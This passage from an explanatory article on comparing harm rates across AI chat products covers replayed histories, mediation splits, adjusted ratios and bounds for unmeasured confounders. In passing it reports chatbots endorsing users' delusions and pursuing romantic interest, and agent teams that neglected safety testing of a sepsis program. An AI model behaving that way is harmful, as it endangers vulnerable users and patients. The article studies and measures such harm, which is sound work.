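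The histories can also affect the replies. Adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 points and its rate of relationship-building behaviours, such as romantic interest, by about 6. An earlier chatbot wrote many of those messages, so the test measures how GPT-5.4 behaves in a conversation that has already gone wrong with another chatbot. Conversations may go wrong less often when GPT-5.4 has written all the replies. The researchers acknowledge that such histories may put a model in situations it would never reach by itself.

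Developers should not be ranked on replays alone, but replays are still useful to engineers, who can run two versions of a model on identical histories and attribute any real difference in the replies to the change they made. Before anyone runs a trial, replays can also expose a model that endorses delusions in most of its replies.

### Splitting a gap into paths

Once an analyst has found a gap between two products, people will want to know where it comes from. *Causal Mediation Analysis Decomposition of Between-hospital Variance* (Chen, Lawson and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same question for hospitals, using patients who have a cancerous kidney removed. Some hospitals keep these patients longer than others, and some use keyhole surgery more often. The researchers wanted to know how much of the difference in length of stay comes from the type of surgery and how much comes from everything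 else.

The method uses a hypothetical case in which a patient goes to one hospital but gets the type of surgery they would have had at another. Suppose we apply it to A and B, but change the share of users who come to harm after their distress escalates on B from 2% to 3%. With A's mix of users, B's harm rate is 0.912% and A's is 0.366%, a gap of 0.546 percentage points. If distress escalated only as often on B as on A, B's rate would be 0.506%. Escalation therefore accounts for 0.406 points of the gap, or 74%, and other paths account for the remaining 0.14 points.

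We could also start from A. If A's users escalated as often as B's, A's rate would rise to 0.632%, so escalation would account for 0.266 percentage points, or 49% of the gap. Both calculations are correct, but only the 74% figure includes the extra harm that arises because escalation is both more common and more dangerous on B. An analyst who publishes only one figure hides this choice.

Comparing 80 hospitals in pairs would take 3,160 comparisons, so Chen and colleagues instead split the overall variation between hospitals into a part from the type of surgery, a part from other paths, and a part from how the two are related. The third part can be negative. Suppose one hospital's choice of surgery adds 2 days to the average stay but its other care saves 1, while a second hospital's choice of surgery saves 2 days and its other care adds 1. The first two parts have variances of 4 and 1, but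 each hospital's stay differs from the average by only 1 day, a variance of 1. The third part is therefore −4, because the two effects partly cancel at each hospital.

These splits need stronger assumptions than the total effect does. One is that the hospital doesn't affect anything that in turn affects both the mediator and the outcome. This assumption will often fail in conversations. For example, an early reply can make a user feel rejected, which can lead both to escalation and to harm by another route.

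A study of AI agents gives an example of such a split. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one Claude agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both. Averaged over five Claude models, the programs built by single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than those built by teams.

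The researchers suspected that each agent in a team left safety to the others. They added three variables to their regression, one at a time. The gap fell from 24.1 points to 18.4 when they accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, to 16.8 when they added whether an agent had noticed harm, and to 3.9 when they added whether one had tried to fix the problem. The three behaviours therefore "mediated" 84% of the gap. On a second task, building a news recommender, they mediated only 16%.

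The percentage comes from the formula

percent mediated = (gap before − gap after) / gap before.

The percentage mediated can take almost any value when the unadjusted gap is small. With Claude Opus 4.6, giving the team a group chat lowered the sepsis score by 2.8 points, or by 10.4 points once the regression included the three behaviours, so the percentage mediated was −270%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, appointing one agent as safety lead improved the score by 15.9 points, but adjustment turned this gain into a loss of 7.8 points, so the percentage was 149%. Neither percentage makes sense as a share of the gap. It is better to report the change in points with a confidence interval. For single agents compared with teams on the sepsis task, that change was 20 points (11 to 30).

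Even the 84% isn't a causal result. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned the team structures but not the agents' behaviours, so only the total effects are causal. For example, in the regression, programs scored 18 points lower when an agent had noticed harm, with the other two behaviours held fixed. This is probably because bad programs gave the agents more harm to notice, since noticing harm is unlikely to make a program worse.

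Making one agent the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system, raised the average sepsis score by 26 points, which is stronger evidence for the researchers' explanation. An experiment with the break reminders mentioned earlier could test the role of long conversations in the same way.

### Three labelled rows

A published comparison should report three results and the purpose of each. These are the results for the original version of A and B.

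| Result | A | B | B divided by A | What it shows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Raw | 0.366% | 0.860% | 2.35 | How common harm is among each product's own users |
| Adjusted for facts fixed before first use | 0.366% | 0.632% | 1.73 | How common harm would be if the same people used each product |
| Mediators held fixed, for explanation only | 0.366% | 0.366% | 1.0 | Whether a gap remains when distress escalates equally often |

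The headline figure should come from the adjusted row, because it estimates the total effect. The raw row should be reported too, to show how much the adjustment changed the result and to help anyone planning support services for each product's users. Engineers can use the bottom row as a reason to look at what makes distress escalate on B. That row needs a clear label, because a company could otherwise quote the 1.0 as proof that its product is no more harmful than its rival's.

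The adjusted row has to use the same mix of users for both products, and the report should state which mix. The choice barely matters in this example, since the ratio would be 1.79 with B's mix and 1.76 with the two groups of users combined.

Ratios of actual to expected harms, like those in many hospital ratings, are riskier to compare. Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2020), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, prove that such a ratio can rank a hospital below another that is worse for every group of patients. Suppose the expected rates of harm are 1 in 10,000 for calm users and 10 in 10,000 for distressed ones. Product X has rates of 2 and 10, and product Y has rates of 2.2 and 11, so X is safer for both groups. But if 90% of X's users are calm and 90% of Y's are distressed, X has 1.47 times its expected harms and Y has only 1.11 times. If each product's rates are instead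 applied to the same mix of users, half calm and half distressed, the overall rates are 6.0 per 10,000 for X and 6.6 for Y, which ranks them correctly.

### Bounds for what nobody measured

Each ratio needs a confidence interval. If A and B had 100,000 users each, the interval around 1.73 would run from about 1.5 to 2.0. The interval accounts for chance but not for unmeasured confounders, so the report should also show how strong such a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

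Suppose some hidden trait, such as a recent bereavement, is *r* times as common among B's users as among A's, even after adjusting for distress on arrival, and multiplies the risk of harm by *k*. The trait distorts the ratio most when all of B's users have it. In that case it inflates the ratio by a factor of

*rk* / (*r* + *k* − 1).

If *r* and *k* are both 2, the factor is at most 4/3, or 1.33. The true ratio could then be as low as 1.30. If the trait were instead twice as common among A's users, the true ratio could be as high as 2.30. To explain away the entire 1.73, *r* and *k* would both have to be about 2.85, or one would have to be even larger.

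Readers can judge whether such a trait is plausible by comparing it with a measured confounder. Distress on arrival is 2.5 times as common on B as on A, and it multiplies the risk of harm by about 2.3 on A and 2.6 on B. A hidden trait with an *r* of 2.5 and a *k* of 2.6 could put the true ratio anywhere from 1.09 to 2.74. So B would still be more harmful, though perhaps only slightly, unless the analyst had missed something more important than distress. This range is much wider than the confidence interval, but a better questionnaire at sign-up might narrow it.

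A regulator or an independent panel, not the developers being compared, should choose the variables, following the sorting procedure described earlier. Each developer has an interest in adjusting for whatever makes its own record look bad. The panel should include clinicians and people who use the products as well as statisticians, because the decision depends on knowing what makes people vulnerable and how they choose an assistant.

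Developers should still give evidence, since they know when each label was recorded and which settings they can change. They should also be able to object in public.
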